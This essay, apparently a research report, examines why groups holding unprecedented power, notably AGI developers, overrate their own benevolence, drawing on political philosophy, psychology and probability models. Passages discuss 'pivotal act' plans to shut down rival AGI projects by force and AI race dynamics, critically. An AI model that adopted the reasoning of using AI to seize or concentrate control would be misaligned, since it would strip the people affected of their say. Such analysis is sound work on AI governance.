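# Why small groups holding unprecedented power tend to overrate their own benevolence

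## What the claim says and what would test it

Small groups that hold great power over other people, or expect to, often believe that their good intentions make them the safest people to hold it. Political philosophers have distrusted that belief for centuries. Whether to trust it has become a practical question again because a few companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

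Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) gives a clear example. Soares, who then ran a nonprofit that researched how to keep advanced AI under control, was answering the objection that no small group should have so much say over humanity's future. He agreed that a competent worldwide effort would be better, but wrote that since none exists, preventing catastrophe "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He vouched for the researchers likely to be in that position as people who take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted.

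The critics claim that small groups with unprecedented power tend to overrate their own benevolence, meaning that they rate their good aims, the constancy of those aims under power, or their judgement in pursuing them higher than the evidence warrants. The critics are not accusing these groups of lying. Because the claim is about a tendency, one modest and accurate group does not refute it. Whether a group overrates itself depends on the evidence it had, not on how things turned out. If three in five comparable groups had behaved well, a group that put its own chance at 99 percent, with no special reason, would be overrating itself even if it went on to behave impeccably.

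### Aims, constancy and judgement

A group is wrong about its aims when they are less good for the people under its power than it believes, perhaps because its members also want credit or victory and do not notice how much. When a group claims constancy, it is predicting how its members will behave with powers that none of them has ever had. Judgement is the ability to turn aims into the intended results, and it can fail even when the aims are good. For example, The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports Musk saying that he backed OpenAI's creation to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, and that the effort may have done the opposite. Musk now has a competing AI company, so he is not a neutral witness, but if he describes his aim truthfully, the failure was in his judgement.

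Soares addresses all three, but unevenly. He supports the researchers' aims by citing the values they share, including concern for future minds. He defends their judgement by arguing that anyone who gets an AGI to do what its makers intend, and ends the danger without killing everyone, has cleared "a very high competence bar". He offers less support for their constancy. His plan requires a group at the height of its power to make the world safe and then pass the larger questions to some healthier process, without locking in its own values. As evidence that the group would do this, he points out that the researchers already want to, and that wanting to correlates with being able to succeed. This is good evidence of what they intend now, but weaker evidence of what they would do after succeeding, when nobody could compel them to hand those questions over.

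Bad aims, corruption by power and poor judgement are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different remedies. Better recruitment might fix bad aims, but it does little for a decent group that power will change. It helps if others can remove such a group from power. A group with poor judgement needs critics it cannot ignore.

Any of these self-ratings can also be absolute ("we are good") or comparative ("we are better than whoever else would hold this power"). Either can be true without the other, since a group of ordinary virtue may still be better than its rival, and an admirable group may have a rival that is just as admirable. To judge the comparative claim, the group also needs to know about other people, whom it usually sees from a distance and while competing with them.

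The comparative claim matters mostly as a premise in a short argument, which this report calls *selection reasoning*: someone will hold this power, we are better intentioned than the others, so it should be us. Soares accepts something like the first premise but resists the rest, since he says that if researchers do the job correctly, it won't matter who did it. Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) describes acquaintances who go further and argue, "sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously", that the best or only way to reduce the risk of human extinction is to help one "aligned" team build safe AGI and then use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch thinks their arguments are flawed and that the conclusion damages the institutions that adopt it.

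### Older forms of the worry

Some earlier writers feared that power would fall to wicked people or make people wicked. Others feared that it would make honest people mistaken. Only the second fear is strictly about overrating one's benevolence, because people who know they are wicked don't overrate theirs.

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), David Hume endorsed a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave with no end but private interest. On this view, a people that relies on the goodwill of its rulers has "no security at all". Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume. But Hume found it somewhat strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and he explained the difference by how people behave in groups. Concern for his honour restrains a man who acts alone. In a party, he can count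 on his colleagues to approve of whatever serves the common interest, and "he soon learns to despise the clamours of adversaries". People who are honest in private will therefore do things for a party that they would not do for themselves. This is much closer to sincere error than the word "knave" suggests, because the members have stopped listening to the only people who would tell them they were behaving badly.

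In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed American constitution on the ground that men are not angels. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, so that rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives". A later passage in the essay also applies to rulers who mean well at the start. There Madison discusses protecting minorities by creating an authority independent of the majority, as hereditary and self-appointed governments do. He called this "a precarious security", because such an authority may take up the majority's unjust views as readily as the minority's rightful interests, and may turn on both.

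The most famous sentence on the subject, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely", comes from a dispute about how historians should judge past popes. In letters of April 1887 that survive as the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, complained that Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman writing a history of the papacy, had been far too gentle with the men who built the Inquisition. Acton meant something harsher than that power leads good people astray. He told Creighton that his own dogma was "the general wickedness of men in authority", and in a list of rules for historians he added that sin is more common, and "unconscious error" less influential, than historians tell us.

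Creighton's answer, written four days later and quoted much less often, is closer to the claim. He wrote that men who "conscientiously thought heresy a crime" had made an intellectual mistake but had not necessarily committed a moral crime. In his view, wrongdoing for the sake of an idea or an institution is still wrongdoing, but it does not disturb the wrongdoer's moral sense in the same way. He also thought that having "a clear and definite ideal of society" was dangerous to those who had it, and gave the medieval Church as his example. But he made an exception for Sixtus IV, the pope who authorised the Spanish Inquisition, conceding to Acton, "I think he knew better."

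Immanuel Kant had already argued in the *Secret Article for Perpetual Peace* (1796) that power damages judgement. He neither expected nor wanted philosophers to become kings, because possessing power "inevitably corrupts the untrammeled judgment of reason". On this account, power can corrupt the judgement of a ruler who has no bad intentions. Kant's remedy was that rulers should let philosophers speak openly, and learn from them. Zhao (2025), in *Kant on the Political Obligation of Philosophers*, reads this as the start of a longer transition in which rulers extend the same freedom to all citizens and finally give up the power to legislate. Kant trusted philosophers because he thought their class was by nature incapable of plotting. This view flattered his own profession, though he asked only that philosophers be heard.

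In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper complained that Plato had taught political thinkers to ask "Who should rule?", which invites the useless answer "the best", since nobody recommends the worst. Popper wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers" cannot do too much damage. He suspected that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, but said his case did not rest on this. It needed only the premise that governments are not always good or wise. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) restated the question as how to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He added that even a benevolent dictator wrongs people by taking away their responsibility for their own affairs.

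Popper objected to the first step of selection reasoning. He argued that people who ask who should rule tacitly assume that someone will hold more or less unchecked power, which leaves only the question of who it should be. He thought this assumption unrealistic, because even a tyrant depends on his secret police and his hangmen and has to make concessions to them. A defender of Soares can reply that Popper's remedy needs institutions able to check power, and Soares's complaint is that for AGI they do not exist. The defender can also point out that Popper thought power stays limited so long as one man cannot gather enough physical force to dominate everyone else and must rely on helpers. An AGI that did the helpers' work might end that dependence. But this second reply also counts against the defender, because ending that dependence would remove the check that has most reliably restrained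 rulers who were wrong about themselves.

### Why the claim is hard to test

To show that a group overrates its own benevolence, an investigator has to know both how benevolent the group thinks it is and how benevolent it actually is. Groups describe their own benevolence in manifestos and charters, but there is no agreed way to measure the real thing. Acton and Creighton disagreed about the same popes and the same Inquisition, partly because Acton judged a man by his worst action while Creighton wanted to recognize degrees of guilt. By Acton's standard, nearly every ruler who thought himself good was overrating himself, while by Creighton's, many were not far off. Results are a poor substitute for a measure of benevolence, because a kind and able group can still preside over a disaster and a vain group can succeed by luck.

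There are also few cases to study. The leading examples are revolutionary parties in power, the wartime atomic scientists and the leading AI companies, and these are not independent trials because the later groups had read about the earlier ones. The list probably leans towards groups that did harm, since a group that declined power leaves less for historians to write about. The comparative claim is harder still to test, because we can't observe how a rival would have used the same power.

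Soares anticipates cynics, replying that they would not have expected researchers to work at keeping their own values out of the future. This reply has some force against the suspicion that the researchers are frauds, but much less against the suspicion that they are sincere and mistaken, because they would hold the same discussions and draw up the same plans if they were.

Critics face the opposite risk, of making a claim that no conduct could refute. Someone who treats a group's confidence as overrating, and its confessed doubt as a subtler kind of overrating, is not testing anything. So it matters to say in advance what would count against the claim. The best evidence would be groups that wrote down, before they had power, how they expected to behave with it, and were right, or at least underrated themselves about as often as they overrated themselves. Groups that gave up power when they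 could have kept it, as some revolutionary leaders did, would count too. Such cases are mainly evidence of constancy, and only if the leaders were not about to lose the power anyway. It would also count against the claim if outsiders with full access to a group's papers rated its benevolence as highly as the group did.

Perhaps nearly everyone overrates their own goodness, and powerful people do so no more than anyone else. The claim would still be true, but the cause would be ordinary human psychology, and power would only make the error more harmful. The stronger claim, that power makes people overrate themselves more, needs its own evidence.

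Testing the claim requires combining several kinds of evidence. Theories of self-deception, which means sincerely holding a flattering or useful belief that one's own evidence does not support, explain how an honest person could misjudge himself and in which direction, but not how often this happens. Examining selection reasoning premise by premise shows what a group would have to know for the conclusion to follow. Many people have rated their own morality in surveys, but most of them had no unusual power. Experimenters can assign power at random to separate its effects from the traits of people who seek it, but the power is slight and usually gone by the end of the session.

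The only evidence about power on this scale is the historical record, which offers few cases and is read with hindsight. Acton advised historians to work from letters and "let a man criminate himself", and private papers can show what members of a group expected of themselves when they had no public to persuade. AI companies have put many of their promises in writing in advance, which makes them easier to check later, though most of the outcomes are not yet known. Trials of corrective methods can also test the claim. If a simple procedure brings people's ratings of themselves closer to what the evidence supports, then there was an error to correct, and the size of the change gives a first idea of how much of it the procedure can remove.

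## Theories of why sincere people misjudge themselves

Honest people may overrate their own goodness for several reasons. They may deceive themselves because people are more persuasive when they believe what they say, or they may want to think well of themselves and so judge the evidence less strictly. Even if nobody's reasoning is biased, the contest for power may favour candidates who overestimate how well they will behave. Once people hold power, their colleagues may stop contradicting them.

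### Self-deception as an aid to persuasion

In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that natural selection favours self-deception because it helps an animal deceive others of its species. He looked for a social benefit because a solitary animal seems to gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself. Lying is stressful, and a suspicious listener can look for signs of it in a liar's eyes, voice or sweating palms. People who don't know that they are saying something false don't show this stress. Trivers proposed that the mind tends to keep the true information in the unconscious and the false version in consciousness, which is the part other people see first.

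Many of the self-deceptions Trivers expected bear on benevolence. People present themselves as good to others and effective at it. They also hold social theories that favour themselves. A husband and wife, for example, may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other hopelessly selfish, but disagree about which is which. People misread their own intentions too. Trivers noticed that when he wanted to go somewhere but couldn't justify the expense, he would leap at a chance to visit a place nearby. His real destination occurred to him only once he was there, when the extra distance was easy to justify. A group could similarly acquire great power without any member consciously aiming for it, if each step made the next one look reasonable.

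He also argued that people who deny a fault often have to blame someone else for it. He once took a corner too sharply, and his baby fell over in the back seat. He heard himself berating his nine-year-old stepdaughter, though he later put her share of the blame at 10 percent at most. Something similar could distort how a group compares itself with its rivals. If two groups are racing for the same power and the members of one deny having any ambition, they have to blame the whole race on the other.

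In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) added that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of lying and may face less retribution if they are found out. They also argued that people who overrate themselves can display more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages. But nobody had yet tested whether people deceive themselves more when they are trying to deceive others. Van der Weele and Schwardmann, two economists who later ran such a test, recall in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that von Hippel and Trivers admitted this.

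*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports an experiment in which 288 people took an intelligence test. Half were then told that they could later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. Before any interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, with a financial incentive to answer honestly. Accurate estimates would have averaged 50 percent. Those told about the €15 averaged 62.0 percent, and the others 57.8 percent. The difference is not statistically significant if one outlier is dropped, but a follow-up with 400 people found a larger one, 60.8 against 54.4 percent.

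The same experiment tested whether confidence raises other people's estimates of a person. The researchers gave participants partly random feedback, so that some became more confident than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about a third of a point. The researchers expected a larger effect when employers had first taken a short tutorial in spotting lies. Instead, the estimated effect was negative, though not reliably so. This result fits poorly with Trivers's explanation that people deceive themselves because liars risk being caught.

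Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring them good news.

These experiments measured beliefs about test performance, not moral self-ratings. The effect on moral self-ratings might be larger, because a would-be ruler has far more than €15 to gain from being believed and goodness is harder to score than an intelligence test. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier questions the theory more broadly. He thinks overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and doubts that such biases are strictly self-deception.

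### The honest revolutionary

Another version of the evolutionary account holds that people change after they win power. Ancestors who used power to take more mates and feed their own children better would have left more descendants, but they could not have won followers by promising to do that. Natural selection may therefore have favoured people who, while out of power, sincerely believe that the present rulers are corrupt and that everyone would gain from their overthrow. A young revolutionary who says this is not lying, even unconsciously. After the victory he discovers that he enjoys power, and he comes to believe that he deserves some reward for his efforts and that the public good requires him to stay.

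In Trivers's model, the self-deceiver still holds the truth somewhere in his mind, and his behaviour may reveal it. Trivers discovered that he was unconsciously stealing small things because he kept finding other people's pens and chalk in his pockets. The young revolutionary has inherited a disposition to enjoy and abuse power, but he has no plan to do so, even an unconscious one. He may describe his present aims accurately and still be wrong about whether they will last. Introspection would not help him much, because the feelings that will change his behaviour have not yet arisen. He would learn more by studying what happened to other sincere people who gained power.

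Foraging bands, in which humans lived for most of their evolutionary history, seem to have been largely egalitarian, and their members resisted anyone who tried to rise far above the rest. This is a problem for the evolutionary account, because if hardly anyone ruled, natural selection had few chances to shape how people respond to ruling. A defender can point to smaller prizes, such as extra influence over how a band shares its meat, but that is far less power than governing a state. The account also fits poorly with rulers who live modestly and use their power mainly to gain more of it.

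Evolutionary stories of this kind are also hard to test, because they can explain almost any outcome. A ruler who clings to office is taken to show the disposition, and one who retires, as George Washington did, is taken to have resisted it. A simpler explanation, which needs no special adaptation, is that decency is usually prudent among equals, because people who are badly treated can retaliate or stop cooperating. Someone who can override everyone else has less reason to compromise. This explanation also predicts that people will be too confident in their own benevolence, since those who have always lived among equals have had little chance to learn how much of their decency was prudence.

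A sincere movement can do harm without being corrupted by power, because some ideals are harmful from the start. A revolutionary who thought killing opponents was acceptable before he gained power, and then killed them, acted on a belief he already held. He may still have overrated his benevolence, but only because he misjudged whether his aims were good. This may be true of the Bolsheviks, as of any other party. Other leaders lie about what they want, so their cases are not evidence for any theory of sincere error.

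### Motivated reasoning

People can also misjudge themselves with no audience to persuade. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of psychological research, Kunda (1990) distinguished wanting an accurate answer from wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer try to build a case that would convince a dispassionate observer, rather than simply adopting the answer. They search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine these into new theories. Someone who hopes to succeed academically may recall more successes than failures and come up with reasons why her personality suits her to study.

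A person can build a case for the answer she wants entirely from true facts, without realizing that she would have remembered different facts if she had wanted a different answer. She can then check her argument, find nothing wrong with it, and still have been biased. Kunda called this state an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she adopted from other psychologists.

But Kunda also held that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". Strong contrary evidence often forces them to give up a welcome conclusion. Motivated reasoning should therefore do most damage where the evidence is loose, and moral words leave a lot of room for interpretation. A stopwatch can show a man that he is not a fast runner, but he can decide from case to case whether benevolence means kind feelings, fair procedures or good results. A minister who postpones an election can cite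 his gentle treatment of opponents as proof of his goodness or, if he jails them, cite the chaos he has prevented. He can also appeal to benefits decades away, which nobody can yet check.

An older objection is that people can misjudge themselves without any motive to do so. In the 1970s, critics argued that people in every experiment offered as proof of motivated reasoning might have reached flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. This explanation fits many aspiring leaders. A woman who has been kind to friends and colleagues for thirty years has real evidence of her kindness. If she infers that she would also be kind with unlimited power, she may just be extrapolating too far.

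Experimenters can partly separate these readings by assigning people a side at random, so that prior beliefs cannot explain which side they favour. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides by lot. Debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and grew more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, but they persisted after an hour of opposing argument and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Some debaters may have been swayed by the arguments they had prepared rather than by a wish for their side to be right. Either way, people whose job is to defend a group's good intentions could come to believe in them.

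Kunda's and Trivers's accounts are fairly compatible, since motivated reasoning may be how people deceive themselves and the advantage of persuading others may be one reason they do it. Their predictions differ on how much an audience matters. A wish to think well of oneself should bias even a diary that no one else will read, while a need to persuade should bias people most when they expect an audience.

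### Who ends up with power

Even if nobody changes and nobody reasons badly, the people who win power may be worse on average than the people who seek it. Suppose that 1,000 people seek a powerful position and all sincerely believe they would stay benevolent if they got it, but only half of them are right. Suppose also that those who are wrong are twice as likely to win, perhaps because they want power more or find it easier to justify breaking a rule to get it. If 1 percent of the 500 who are right win, and 2 percent of the 500 who are wrong, then 5 winners will stay benevolent and 10 will not, though all 15 believe they will.

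If *p* is the share of candidates who would stay benevolent, and the others are *r* times as likely to win, then the share of winners who stay benevolent is *p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at one half and *r* at 2, this is one third. If candidates have to win three contests in a row, each with the same twofold bias, *r* becomes 8 and the share falls to one ninth. With a better pool, in which 90 percent of candidates would stay benevolent, a single contest with a twofold bias leaves about 82 percent of the winners benevolent.

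Selection can produce overrating even among people who started out with no bias. If each of the 1,000 candidates had correctly put their chance of staying benevolent at 50 percent, winners who kept that estimate would be overrating themselves, because only a third of winners will stay benevolent. To stay accurate, they would have to treat their win as evidence against themselves, which few people do just after winning. Whether candidates who understand this should stand aside depends on who would take their place.

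The result depends on *r*, and the evidence about it is mixed. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* (2017) describes the view that people who rise quickly are often ruthless to begin with, and cites research linking manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy with low honesty and humility. But it also reports that sociable, emotionally stable people tend to rise in any group. In one American college sorority, the members who gained influence over time had better social skills and tried to look out for the whole house, though it is unclear how far this applies to men. If such people were twice as likely to win as everyone else, 10 of the 15 winners in the example would stay benevolent.

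*r* probably depends on how an institution chooses its leaders. A civil war rewards different people from an election or a contest for investors' money. Beliefs matter as well as temperament. Someone who isn't ruthless but expects an enormous benefit in the distant future can justify almost any step towards power now, and so may compete as hard as a ruthless person.

Confidence may also affect who gains power. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. They warned that people may reward the more self-deceived candidate rather than the more accomplished one. If this is also true of moral confidence, candidates who doubt their own virtue will find it harder to persuade others to trust them with power.

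### A group that stops hearing objections

Hume's point that a party's members learn to ignore their adversaries has a modern counterpart in research on small-group decisions. In *Groupthink* (1971), the psychologist Irving Janis studied the records of American policy disasters, including the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that close-knit groups under stress come to value agreement over criticism. His eight symptoms of groupthink include an unquestioning belief in "the inherent morality of their in-group", which inclines members to ignore the moral consequences of their decisions, and a stereotyped view of enemy leaders as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak or stupid to be dangerous.

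Janis thought a group could stop questioning its own ideas without anyone making threats or giving orders. Members go easy on one another's ideas and then on their own. A member with doubts keeps quiet because everyone else seems to agree, and the others take that silence as agreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the historian and presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger set out strong objections in a memorandum to President Kennedy but said little in the meetings. Senator William Fulbright, an outsider whom Kennedy had invited, voiced his misgivings to the group. When he finished, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

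The evidence for moral overconfidence in particular is thin and usually consists of what people did not say. In Janis's Vietnam example, President Johnson's advisers chose bombing targets at a regular Tuesday lunch by weighing four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis suspected that having this factor on the checklist made the advisers feel morally justified, but he admitted that he had little evidence for this. An adviser could reply that a group indifferent to civilians would have left civilian casualties off the list.

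Trivers also suggested that an organisation can come to deceive itself by deceiving the public, drawing on the physicist Richard Feynman's analysis of the 1986 Challenger disaster. In the 1960s the American space agency NASA had public backing for a moon landing and could design its vehicle rationally. Afterwards it had to sell the costly space shuttle to Congress as a cheap one, and according to this analysis its managers stopped wanting to hear the facts about safety from their own engineers. Trivers conceded that such evidence was only suggestive, because people study disasters in retrospect.

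*Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (Aldag, 2022) reviews attempts to test Janis's theory and finds remarkably little support for it as a whole. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in an experiment where participants role-played a decision. The results supported two of them, and seven other relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. An earlier study found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less and dissented more, perhaps because people who feel secure with one another are more willing to argue.

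Janis meant his theory for groups facing grave decisions under severe stress, which role-playing in a laboratory imitates poorly. But this defence also makes the theory harder to test. A narrower claim survives: people often keep quiet when they believe everyone else agrees. Aldag points out that this idea is older than Janis's theory. Isolation from critics may therefore affect a group's opinion of its own goodness more than closeness among friends does. A group that regularly hears from the people it affects might judge itself more accurately than one that hears only from admirers, even if the first is friendly and the second quarrelsome.

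### Observations that would separate the explanations

To isolate the effect of having to persuade others, a researcher could privately ask people how benevolent they are, after telling only some of them that they will soon have to convince an audience. Trivers would expect that group to rate themselves higher. To test for motivated reasoning, the researcher could replace "benevolent" with something easy to check, such as whether they will leave office on a stated date. If people merely exploit the vagueness of moral words, their predictions should become more accurate. The honest revolutionary would probably still predict wrongly, because he sincerely expects to leave.

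Selection cannot work on people who receive power by lottery or, for the most part, by birth. If it matters much, such rulers should stay benevolent more often than rulers who fought for power. History offers only a rough comparison, because hereditary rulers also grow up expecting to rule. Insulation can be tested by comparing what group members write in private with what they say in meetings. Schlesinger's memorandum, for example, expresses doubts that he kept but that disappeared from the group. If members sound as self-satisfied in their private papers as in their minutes, the error may have begun before they met.

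Private papers also help to identify liars and people whose ideals were harmful from the start. Liars may reveal in their letters that they knew better, while people with harmful ideals may have defended in their early writings what they later did. A leader who condemned censorship for years and began to justify it only after taking office looks more like the honest revolutionary than like someone whose aims were bad all along.

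Real groups may show all of these errors at once. Someone who has deceived himself about his motives may be more persuasive as a result, win power partly because of that, and then appoint people who admire him. Psychologists can separate these effects by assigning power at random, but then they can't study who wins it. Even if an experiment found that power changed nobody, the wrong people might still tend to win it.

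## The argument that power is safer with us than with our rivals

A group's belief in its own goodness does little harm until the group treats it as a reason to take power. Selection reasoning supplies the reason. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. Someone will hold this power.
2. We have better intentions than anyone else who might hold it.
3. The group with the best intentions now will be the safest holder later.
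4. By competing for the power, we can keep it from a worse holder without doing as much harm along the way.

If all four are true, a group that cares about other people has a good reason to compete. Most people who argue this way state only that someone will hold the power and that they mean better than the others, and they take the rest for granted.

### What confidence is worth as evidence

The members of such a group usually feel sure of their good intentions. That feeling is evidence only if it is more common in groups that will stay benevolent than in groups that won't. Suppose that 30 percent of groups would stay benevolent with great power, that 95 percent of those feel sure of themselves, and that 90 percent of the others do too. Out of 1,000 groups, 300 would stay benevolent, and 285 of them feel sure. Of the 700 that would not, 630 feel sure. So only 285 of the 915 confident groups,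 about 31 percent, are right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(benevolent | sure) = (0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 0.31

Feeling sure has raised the group's chances by about one percentage point, because the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, is only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Ten confident members would raise the figure only to 42 percent even if their feelings counted as independent pieces of evidence, which they don't, since colleagues reassure one another.

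These percentages are invented, and a group might have good reason to start above 30 percent. But if it started at 80, feeling sure would raise the figure only to 81. Self-doubt wouldn't show that a group will stay benevolent either, because in the example only 18 percent of the groups that feel unsure would do so.

Some evidence would distinguish groups that would stay benevolent from those that wouldn't. Suppose that 60 percent of the groups that would stay benevolent, but only 15 percent of the others, give outsiders the legal power to dismiss them. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so learning that a group has done this raises the probability that it would stay benevolent from 30 percent to 63 percent.

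Even a group that is right about its good intentions must also keep them and have the judgement to carry them out. Suppose a group has a 90 percent chance of having good aims, a 70 percent chance of keeping them once in power, and a 70 percent chance of pursuing them competently. If these are independent, its chance of holding power safely is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 44 percent. A rival with a 70 percent chance of good aims and the same chances on the other two counts has a 34 percent chance. The group's 20-point advantage in aims gives it only a 10-point advantage in safety. If the rival is also more likely to keep its aims or pursue them competently, that advantage may disappear.

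### Rivals who all think they are the safest

If five rival groups each believe they would be the safest holder of some power, at least four of them are wrong. A member of one group who knew only this should put the chance that her own group is the safest at no more than one in five. To justify a higher estimate, she needs evidence that the other groups couldn't produce about themselves. The claim that her group thinks about safety all the time isn't enough if every group could make it.

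This doesn't prove that any particular group is wrong, or that all five are equally good. Both sides in a war may feel sure they are in the right when only one has invaded the other. But a neutral observer can check who invaded and judge between them on that basis, regardless of how either side feels.

The rivals may also mean different things by "safest". A government official may mean least likely to let a foreign power dominate, while an engineer means least likely to cause an accident. If each group judges safety by its own values, they can all be right, because each is probably the best at pursuing what it wants. But then a group's claim to be safest gives people with other values no reason to accept its rule.

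### When any one group can act alone

Even unbiased groups can produce a bad result if each can act without the others' consent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how, when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefit tends to act, which it calls the unilateralist's curse. In the mid-nineteenth century, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm", had a dozen or two sent from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

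Suppose a plan is harmful, and each of *N* independent, unselfish actors has probability *p* of wrongly judging it good. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each actor has a 10 percent chance of error, this is about 41 percent with five actors and 65 percent with ten.

Even if the actors' estimates are very accurate on average, the most favourable one decides what happens. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and overpay. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than her own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues worked out a similar correction for an example where plans are as likely to be good as bad and the estimates are fairly noisy. A lone actor should go ahead whenever a plan looks better than doing nothing. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the plan looks better by about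 half a typical error, and with four, by a full typical error.

They assume, however, that the act has the same value whoever performs it, which is false if the selection reasoning is right. The curse therefore bears directly on whether anyone should build a dangerous technology, and only indirectly on who should control it. But the same arithmetic also applies to control. If five groups would all misuse a power, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it can be trusted, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will try to take it. Real groups' errors are not fully independent, because their members read the same books and often know one another. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 10 percent, but their agreement would then be no stronger evidence than one group's opinion.

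If the actors put the plan to a vote, the result may be skewed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought the plan was bad may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so they would be missing from a vote among those able to act. This is a serious problem for groups racing to build something, because most of the competitors have already decided that building it is worthwhile. Their majority view may not match that of the people who will have to live with the result.

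The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without permission have often done great good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, would presumably have voted against it, yet many people are glad that Daniel Ellsberg leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that some excess boldness helped.

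But none of these people gained lasting power over those they meant to help. Tubman freed people from their masters, and Ellsberg told the public what its government was hiding. Someone can admire them and still distrust a group that appoints itself guardian of everyone else. The essay also holds that well-meaning people acting alone are at most a minor factor in fields such as weapons technology, where the dangers are widely understood. That is doubtful, since fear of a German bomb led at least one physicist to help start work on a British one despite grave misgivings.

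### "If we don't, someone worse will"

A group may accept all this and reply that holding back would change nothing, because someone else would go ahead. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish version, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would take the job if he refused. Glover noticed that this argument would excuse almost anything, since there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a torturer. Yet he thought it hard to refute if acts are judged by their consequences.

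Glover's answer was to count more of the consequences. The scientist could have spent those years on useful research, which his replacement might not have chosen. Taking the job makes it more respectable among colleagues who value his opinion, while publicly refusing it might make it less so. He may plan to work slowly to delay the weapons, but deceiving his employer every day may make it hard to stay honest elsewhere. Glover also counted what he called spirals, effects that feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because it is losing value and so lower its value further.

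But Glover did not think such effects always settle the matter. A scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might have a stronger case for taking the job. He also rejected the idea that people should just keep their own hands clean, since others may suffer as a result. He illustrated this with a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel tries to pull a wicked woman out of a lake of fire with an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

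Glover's scientist claims only that his replacement would do the same harm. A group that uses selection reasoning claims that its replacement would do more, which gives it a positive reason to compete and not just an excuse. Whether the reason is good enough depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the chance that by competing the group displaces a worse rival, *g* the difference between the chance of disaster in the rival's hands and in its own, and *r* the extra risk of disaster that it creates by making the race more intense. Then:

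net reduction in risk = (*d* × *g*) − *r*

If a group has a 20 percent chance of displacing a rival who is 10 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, competing lowers the risk of disaster by 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. If its entry also adds 2 points of race risk, there is no net benefit. If the group has overrated itself and is only 5 points safer than the rival, competing lowers the risk by 1 point and adds 2, for a net increase of 1 point. The group may also displace someone safer than itself, which would reduce the benefit further. And if five groups make this calculation and all decide to compete, each adds to the race risk, but at most one ends up in sole control.

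The risk from racing may be large. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is how much the team thinks it or the world loses when a rival succeeds.

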